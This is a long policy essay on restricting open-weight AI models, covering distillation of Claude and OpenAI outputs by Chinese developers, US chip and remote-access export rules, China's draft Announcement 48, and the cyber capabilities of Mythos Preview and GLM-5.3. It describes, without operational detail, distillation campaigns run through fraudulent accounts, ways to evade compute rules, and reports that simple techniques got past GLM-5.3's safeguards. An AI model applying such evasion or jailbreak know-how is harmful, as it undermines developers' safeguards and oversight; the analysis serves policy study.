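GPT-3 is the best example in favour of restraint. OpenAI described the model in a long paper, so the main ideas were public, but nobody released a comparable open model for almost two years. GPT-3 was expensive to train, and few organisations had both the money and a reason to give the result away. EleutherAI, which Leahy helped to found, set out to build and release an open equivalent, but in early 2022 its largest model was still far smaller than GPT-3. A delay of that length gives governments and security teams substantial time to prepare for a new ability.

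DeepSeek took only four months to match o1-preview with R1, even though OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek was already a strong developer and had released its V3 base model in December. OpenAI had also made clear that using reinforcement learning to train a model to think longer before answering worked well. Knowing this can save a competitor many failed experiments, even if it has to work out the details itself.

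Three cases can't establish a trend, and people remember these because someone did catch up. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI announced each model and explained something about how it worked. The cases therefore show how quickly others follow a developer that goes first, but not what they would have done if OpenAI had never built the model.

### Training on the leader's answers

The claim that followers' timing doesn't depend on the leader is hardest to defend if the followers train on the leader's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission.

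In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The company gives these minimum numbers of exchanges with Claude:

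| Developer | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million from May to July |

Alibaba allegedly used the answers to help train several versions of Qwen and used Claude to help develop its training systems. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned the answers as if they came from their own models, and kept exchanges for training.

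MiniMax provides the most direct evidence that leaders affect followers' work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, MiniMax was adjusting its training data in response to Anthropic's releases.

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had found people trying to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before answering. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether one group was responsible for all of it.

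These accusations come from competitors that have not published the underlying records. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI also did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic has another interest in making the accusation, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

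The US government accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to its architecture. The dates support part of this denial. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop K3, but Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the requests in OpenAI's figures peaked. The requests at that peak could only have helped a later version, but the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic says began in May could have helped K3.

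Several Chinese developers probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale, since Anthropic's reports are detailed and OpenAI describes similar behaviour. It is much less certain how much this improved their models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected, but nobody outside the companies can compare Kimi K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers.

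Outside analysts mostly think that distillation helps Chinese developers but doesn't fully explain their progress. Just Security, a website on national security law, concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would affect some Chinese developers mainly in post-training, slowing updates between major versions. He expected limits on computing power to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. So if the leading American developers disappeared, their Chinese competitors would probably keep building models, but more slowly and with more of their own experiments.

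### What leaders can do about it

Closed developers have several ways to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, checks new customers more carefully, shares information with other companies and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. OpenAI banned or restricted accounts and closed a route used to recover hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July, but the same method no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

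Bans alone don't stop a determined developer. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers, which limits how strict a company that depends on selling access can be.

Withholding the model from the public seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. Developers without access to a model can't train on its answers, though the lack of attempts could also be partly because they were satisfied with the public models.

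"Someone will build it anyway" is a weaker objection to limiting access to a model than to merely withholding its weights. Suppose a company keeps a model's weights private but sells access to everyone. A competitor distils the model and publishes the result, which Anthropic warns is unlikely to keep the original safeguards. Withholding the weights would then have delayed an open version but not prevented it. If the company had offered the model only to a few hundred trusted customers, the competitor would have had to do more of the work itself.

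### Would anyone publish it?

A rival that builds an equally good model may keep it closed too. If Anthropic had decided not to build Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI or Google might well have met the demand, but neither publishes the weights of its best model. At the frontier, the evidence is therefore against the premise that others would release at least as openly.

The premise is much more plausible a few months behind the frontier, where several companies regularly publish weights. Tunguz, an investor, noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's preview of Qwen3.8 came out three days apart in July 2026. If Moonshot had withheld the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn, the best open model would at first have been much weaker. But Tencent launched Hy4 at about the same time, and in Tencent's own tests the two models performed about equally well. If those tests are fair, withholding the weights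 would have delayed open models of roughly this quality by only a few days or weeks.

One open developer can do little by holding back when several others are close behind, though the leading closed developers can do more. But open developers' decisions also depend on what their competitors do. Zuckerberg cited competition with Chinese open-weight models as a reason for Meta to publish weights again, and DeepSeek's success probably influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Each release gives competitors another reason to release something, which is one of Glover's spirals. Since developers respond to each other, a few well-known ones might also be able to slow the spiral by holding back.

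### Does openness make the race tighter?

How many developers can build a model depends partly on what others have published. The philosopher Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness makes competition closer. He was writing mainly about source code and scientific ideas. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the frontier.

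Bostrom thinks developers in a close race have more to lose by being cautious. Suppose a company finishes an advanced AI system and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a two-year lead, it can do this work and still be ahead. If competitors are only two months behind, the careful company loses its lead to one that skips the work. It would also lose its lead if its safety measures made the system much slower or less capable. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will take the risk, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

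On this account, a company that publishes its methods helps make it true that "someone will build it anyway." It can't then excuse its later decisions by treating the number of capable competitors as something it had no influence over.

Bostrom doesn't think this settles whether openness is good. A close race makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI and keep the benefits, and OpenAI originally chose to be open partly for that reason. He also expects small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. He is mainly concerned with how close the competition will be when developers build the most powerful systems.

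Other people think that open models make racing less attractive, because they reduce the profit from winning. A 2024 post by the LessWrong user jessicata, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, sets this out in a simple economic model. One company sells a closed model and a free open model is also available. Customers will pay only for the difference in value between them, so the company's revenue is

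*n* × *m* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))

where *n* is the number of customers and *m* is the number of days. The closed model cost *y* to train and the open one cost *x*, and *f* gives the daily value to a customer of a model with a given training cost.

Suppose a million customers each value the open model at $1 a day, the company's current model at $2 and a planned upgrade at $3. Over 300 days, the current model would earn $300 million and the upgrade $600 million, so upgrading is worth an extra $300 million.

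Now suppose everyone expects the open model to improve after 100 days, to a value of $2.50. The company's current model would earn $100 million by then and nothing afterwards. The upgrade would earn $200 million in the first 100 days and another $100 million in the remaining 200, so upgrading would earn only $200 million more than not upgrading. If training the upgrade costs $250 million, the company would train it in the first case but not in the second.

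The open model has this effect only if it overtakes the company's current model. If its value rose only from $1 to $1.50, the company would earn less whether or not it upgraded, but upgrading would still add $300 million. The calculation leaves out anything the company could learn from the open model that would make its own training cheaper.

This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because openness can increase the number of companies able to compete while reducing what each can earn by winning. Which effect matters more depends on why the companies are racing. In the comments on the post, one reader argues that founders tend to be so confident of success that lower expected profits would take a long time to slow them down. Another describes a developer that wants to remain the maker of the best open model for prestige, so it brings forward its own release when a competitor releases a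 model.

Governments may care even less about profit. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, winning an AI race is worth less to a country and losing is less bad, so both sides have less reason to hurry. Published weights could have the same effect, since the rival wouldn't need to steal them. But a commenter on jessicata's post suggests that a government that had given up on catching up might reconsider once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. If it also believed that the first country to gain a large enough lead would dominate the others, it could start spending much more on AI even if there was little money to be made from it.

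## Can companies and governments restrict access to capable models?

A developer that withholds a model may persuade others to do the same, but it can't force them to, whereas governments sometimes can. Companies and governments can restrict access when a developer gets chips to train a model, secures the weights, or decides whether to publish them, and when hosting sites and cloud companies distribute published weights to users.

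| Point of control | Who can act | What evasion takes | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computing | Governments of countries that design chips or host data centres | Hidden ownership, smuggling or home-made chips | Still limits large training runs, but not fine-tuning |
| Custody of unreleased weights | The developer, sometimes under government orders | Theft or a leak | No effect |
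| The decision to publish | The developer and its government | Publishing anonymously or from another country | No effect on that model |
| Hosting sites and cloud providers | The companies and the governments they answer to | Another website, or one's own hardware | Makes large models harder to run, but barely affects small ones |
| End users | Employers, courts and police | Using a private machine | Can punish misuse, but rarely prevents it |

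### Chips and rented computing

US export controls have kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China for years. But the controls covered only the chips themselves, so a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in Singapore or Malaysia. In January 2026 the US set conditions for selling some chips to China directly. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the US. Buyers also have to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

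The US has extended its chip export controls to rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send them advanced chips if it knows they will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The restriction covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

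The rule can also apply to chips a data centre has already installed. The data centre has to get permission before it starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping.

The obvious way to evade the rule is to rent through a company whose Chinese ownership is hard to trace. A developer could also rent less than the threshold in each of several places. This could help with experiments that don't need to be connected, but not with a single large training run, because data centres that share computing or workloads count together.

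The Vanguard USA (2026) reports on a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that don't get the licences they need could face future export restrictions, and countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own exports to the US.

### What 750 chips can do

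Twelve million units is about the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch's calculation, which The Vanguard USA cites. At the chip speed used in the earlier cost estimates, 750 H100s do 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then take

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 67 million seconds

or a little over two years. The table applies the same calculation to other jobs, using the earlier estimates for Kimi and Cursor.

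| Training job | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ | 17 minutes |
| Pre-training Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| All the pre-training behind Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 months |
| What Cursor added to make Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 years |
| The largest Chinese training runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
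| A run five times as large | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to repeat Kimi K2's pre-training in a few months without anyone needing a licence. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to a new flagship model, since a model that takes two years to train would probably be out of date when finished. It also hinders the most ambitious post-training, such as Cursor's.

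The true times could be as little as about half these estimates, because DeepSeek trained V3 largely with eight-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But even one year is a long time for a single training run.

The threshold hardly limits the use of existing models. The 16-chip set-up for Kimi K3 uses H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s, so a company could rent enough chips for 46 such set-ups and stay below the threshold.

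The rule applies to both open-weight and closed models. In practice, it affects open-weight models more, because Chinese companies make most of the best ones, while the leading developers of closed models are American.

### Early reports of delays

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. According to VOA, the company had expected to release it that month, and one of Reuters' sources said the new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The warning that Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart was based on the company losing all access to computing abroad.

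It is too early to conclude that the rule has delayed anything. Reuters published its report a week after the rule took effect, and a model due in November should have been almost finished by then. In guidance released on 1 December, BIS also gave some data centres that already served Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and said it would judge each request separately.

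Z.ai also seems an unlikely company for the rule to hurt first. According to the analyst Paul Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad, while Z.ai has been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. The evidence would be stronger if the companies that rent the most data centre capacity abroad released their 2027 flagship models late and the others did not.

Chinese chips could eventually make the rule less effective. China Telecom pre-trained the open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). Even if each chip did only half as much useful work as an H100, together they could finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under five months.

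That calculation assumes the whole system keeps working for five months. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can do this, and says China still struggles to provide enough computing power for training. Xing4.1-Preview has only 17 billion active parameters, so training it probably took much less computation than training the largest Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading US models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

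### Keeping unreleased weights private

A closed developer has to prevent theft of its model's weights, and large weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief would need about three and a half hours to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes. If the developer limits outgoing data to ten megabits a second, copying takes about two weeks, which gives the security team much more time to notice. Such limits do less to stop an employee who has physical access to the machines.

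A government can also require an export licence for the weights of closed models. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first such US control. It covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. There is little point in restricting exports of closed weights when anyone can download better ones.

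BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, usually called the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. The November 2026 rule on rented computing formally withdrew it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated use of a model through an API as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the legal basis for this. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export as long as the users did not receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have it.

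The order seems to have lasted only a few weeks. The 6 July issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, China, lists the withdrawal of an export-control order on Anthropic's main models, probably the same order.

The November rule avoids some of this legal problem because it requires a licence for the chips, which BIS has long controlled, and makes the licence depend on who will use them.

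### China's Announcement 48

China's government is considering controls on model weights. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry had spoken to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign downloads of their weights, according to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026). The draft that followed is milder than those talks suggested.

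On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

For the most advanced models, companies would need a licence to export the "core technology". This includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the design, and methods for training or running the model more efficiently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives three thresholds, and a model needs to meet only one:

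- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains which models these thresholds would cover. No released Chinese model seems to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that.

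The parameter threshold matters more at the moment. Four Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion too. But a developer could avoid the rule by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The third threshold, which the draft calls a "global leading" level, is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms, but the draft doesn't specify which rankings count, and they often disagree. A model could qualify for its overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide, so a small, cheap model could fall under the rule because it is popular.

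News reports and lawyers disagree about how widely the thresholds apply. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes them as covering models trained on "important data", which roughly means information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. But JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, treats such data as a separate reason for control. It explains that a model trained on very little important data can escape that restriction but still need a licence because of its size or ability. Akin reads the draft the same way.

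The draft would also ban some exports outright, including models trained on "core data" (a more sensitive category than important data) and AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

### What the Chinese draft would allow

A company's duties would depend on how it makes a restricted model available abroad. The commerce ministry explained its plans in answers that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduced:

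| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, app, website or online software service | No export licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence needed |
| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
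| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence may be available |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says automatic licences should let companies export almost as soon as they file the paperwork. If so, releasing a model's weights openly will be easier than giving them to a single foreign customer, even though open release makes them available to everyone. The ministry says it treats open release more lightly to support open-source AI.

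An automatic licence can still give the government some control, because officials would know about a release beforehand and could ask the company to delay or change it. The draft's controls would not cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules take effect.

The draft also makes it easier to sell access from China than to export the weights. If Alibaba ran a restricted model on servers in Singapore or Virginia, it would need a licence because it would be moving the technology abroad, though it could qualify for an automatic one if it owns the cloud. Serving the same customers from China would require no export licence, but some of them would not want to send their data there.

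### Registration before export

One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the 40 listed technologies, and this will continue until the revised list takes effect. The duty covers exports that companies had started but not finished by that date. They have to register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
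- authorise someone abroad to use it;
- come under the ownership or control of a foreign company.

The ministry can add other situations later. It asks companies to state their own identity, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The requirement about foreign ownership follows the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government made the companies reverse the deal.

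It is less clear when an open release requires registration, because a public download has no single recipient or contract. ChinaTalk notes that the form asks about exports without a contract, a question that could be meant for open releases, and that companies must decide for themselves whether to register.

DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have registered within a week. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a 22 October post in which an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster claimed that both companies had completed registration and the procedures for open release and overseas use. But Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post named no models, destinations or official documents.

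The headline's word "approval" is also too strong if these were only registrations. JT&N explains that registration is separate from a licence and is mainly a way for the government to learn what companies are exporting. The post was meant to reassure companies that they could keep selling abroad, so its examples were probably chosen to be encouraging.

The draft has not stopped open releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the registration duty was in force. On 20 November, five days after the comment period ended, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. The promised automatic licences remain a proposal until the government publishes the final list.

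### US policy on open weights

The US government has considered restricting open weights but has mostly left them alone. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights was consistent with that recommendation.

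NTIA wrote its report before DeepSeek released R1, when Meta was the best-known open developer. The debate in Washington has since turned partly to Chinese models. The US government could try to stop American companies from publishing weights or stop people in the US from using Chinese models, and the two policies would face different legal obstacles.

Export law is the most obvious way to stop publication, but US export rules generally don't cover information and software that anyone can freely obtain. The government could write an exception for powerful models, as it did when it kept some published encryption software under export control.

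That example also shows how such an exception could fail in court. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges decided that the code was speech and that the licensing system violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could settle the question. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

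Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers read to learn how something works and to discuss it. Nobody can read billions of weights this way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for copying protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because of what it did. A government could argue that weights are even more like a machine than that program was. Developers could reply that researchers publish weights so others can study them and test scientific claims.

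Whether companies and governments can restrict access might depend on how narrow the restriction is. A rule covering only models proven able to help make biological weapons would be much easier to defend than a ban on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would include many harmless ones.

A ban on Chinese models would raise different legal problems. Presidents often restrict foreign business under a law on economic emergencies, but Congress amended that law in 1988 to protect trade in "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this protection when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Developers could claim the same protection for model weights, but courts have not decided whether weights qualify.

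Congress can pass a more specific law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld one that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US. But the Court relied mainly on the danger that China could collect Americans' data. That argument is weaker against a downloaded model, which can run on an American server without sending anything to China. Congress would probably have to show that Chinese models were dangerous in some other way, such as being easier for attackers to manipulate.

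A ban would therefore be legally possible but uncertain, and easier to enforce against large companies than against individuals. The government has much more freedom to decide which models its own agencies and contractors use.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Hugging Face could remove a model voluntarily or under a US court order, but it would also have to find and remove every modified version. Removal wouldn't affect the copies people already have, and they could still share the files directly or through ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

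Removing a published model works best soon after publication, before many people have made copies. It also works better for very large models, because storing and sending more than a terabyte is expensive, while a small model can be kept available on a memory stick.

Cloud companies have more influence because most people can't run a model like Kimi K3 on their own hardware. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services and other American cloud providers. If the US ordered these providers to stop hosting Chinese models, many businesses would have to switch to an American or European model or move to another cloud.

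A cloud company can easily remove a model from the products it offers. Stopping customers from renting chips and loading the weights privately is harder, because the cloud company would have to inspect what they run, and many customers pay extra for protection against such inspection. Companies that already run a model themselves, as Revolut does, wouldn't need the cloud company to offer it.

Cloud restrictions therefore give governments some control over the largest open models, at least until ordinary computers can run them. Compression already reduces this control, since a compressed Kimi K3 can run on a single machine that many businesses could afford.

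### End users

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but nobody has this control over a model on a private computer. A law could forbid people from possessing certain weights, but police would rarely have a reason to search for them. The law would mostly affect companies that try to follow it, and would do little to stop someone who already plans to commit a crime.

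Governments can still punish what people do with a model, such as fraud or hacking, and can make companies responsible for harm caused by the models they use. They can also control access to what a criminal needs besides the model. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Such controls protect against misuse of both open and closed models, but only when the harm requires something outside the computer.

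## What does delaying or limiting open release gain and cost?

Most restrictions delay access to capable models but don't prevent it permanently. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with the time and what other people go without while they wait.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named this period the "adaptation buffer" in 2025. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she bases her argument on the fact that any given level of AI ability quickly gets cheaper to match, even though the best models cost more and more to train.

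A government that wants to track the most advanced systems can therefore watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. It is much harder to keep terrorists from getting a model that can help them make a biological weapon, because the ability they need stays the same while the price of a model with that ability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs need less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls have been very costly even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

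Toner therefore rejects permanent restriction in favour of using the time before a dangerous ability spreads. In simple terms,

length of the buffer = date when the ability becomes widely available − date when people can see it coming

Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology. Earlier forecasts have the advantage of taking nothing away from people who use open models.

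Toner suggests using the time to build better defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread. They argued that controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

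Delaying open release helps some defenders more than others. Suppose the delay lasts five months. A bank that updates its software within a week needs very little of that time, while a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years will still be vulnerable when the delay ends. An extra month would make the most difference to an organisation that needs about six months to prepare.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but no experience of controlling machines more capable than people.

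### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help.

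In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that comparable models have now reached the public. The most important was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 0 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, a weaker model | 16 June | 70 |
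| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected security partners access | 14 August | 129 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | About 143 |

Defenders therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks. Z.ai added the last two weeks by delaying the release of the weights while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

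Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This suggests that the delay was useful, but finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker writes a fix and they install it. If makers had fixed half of the 10,000 flaws by late August and a typical user had installed 60% of those fixes, that user would have been protected against 3,000 of the flaws. The true number could be much higher or lower, and defenders would have found some of the flaws without Mythos Preview.

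Slow installation of security fixes matters more as models improve, because a published fix can show attackers a flaw that remains on systems without the fix. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unfixed flaws would increase. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned public information about two known flaws into a working attack on the Chrome browser. The attack took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

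### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

In a test of attacks on part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%, while two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

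GLM-5.3 did less well on longer operations. The security research firm Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to Mythos Preview at writing individual attacks but well behind the newest closed models at completing long ones.

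Fasano and colleagues also say that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The model does have safeguards, so this is a judgement about their strength. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Tom's Hardware reports that the released version refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. But in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

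Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells closed models and was considering a stock-market listing when it published them. Z.ai has the opposite interest, and promoted GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Mythos, arguing that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control the best tools for cyber defence. Anthropic's main finding about GLM-5.3's abilities is still credible, because the US government's testing centre, which has no model to sell, also judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The centre put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

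Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power. This would deter a teenager with a laptop, but not a criminal group that can rent servers.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, news reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 organisations responded with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* credits it to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. (Huang resigned on 12 November, and NVIDIA named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive.)

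The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers more control. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that did not sign.

| Organisation | Signed? | Commercial interest |
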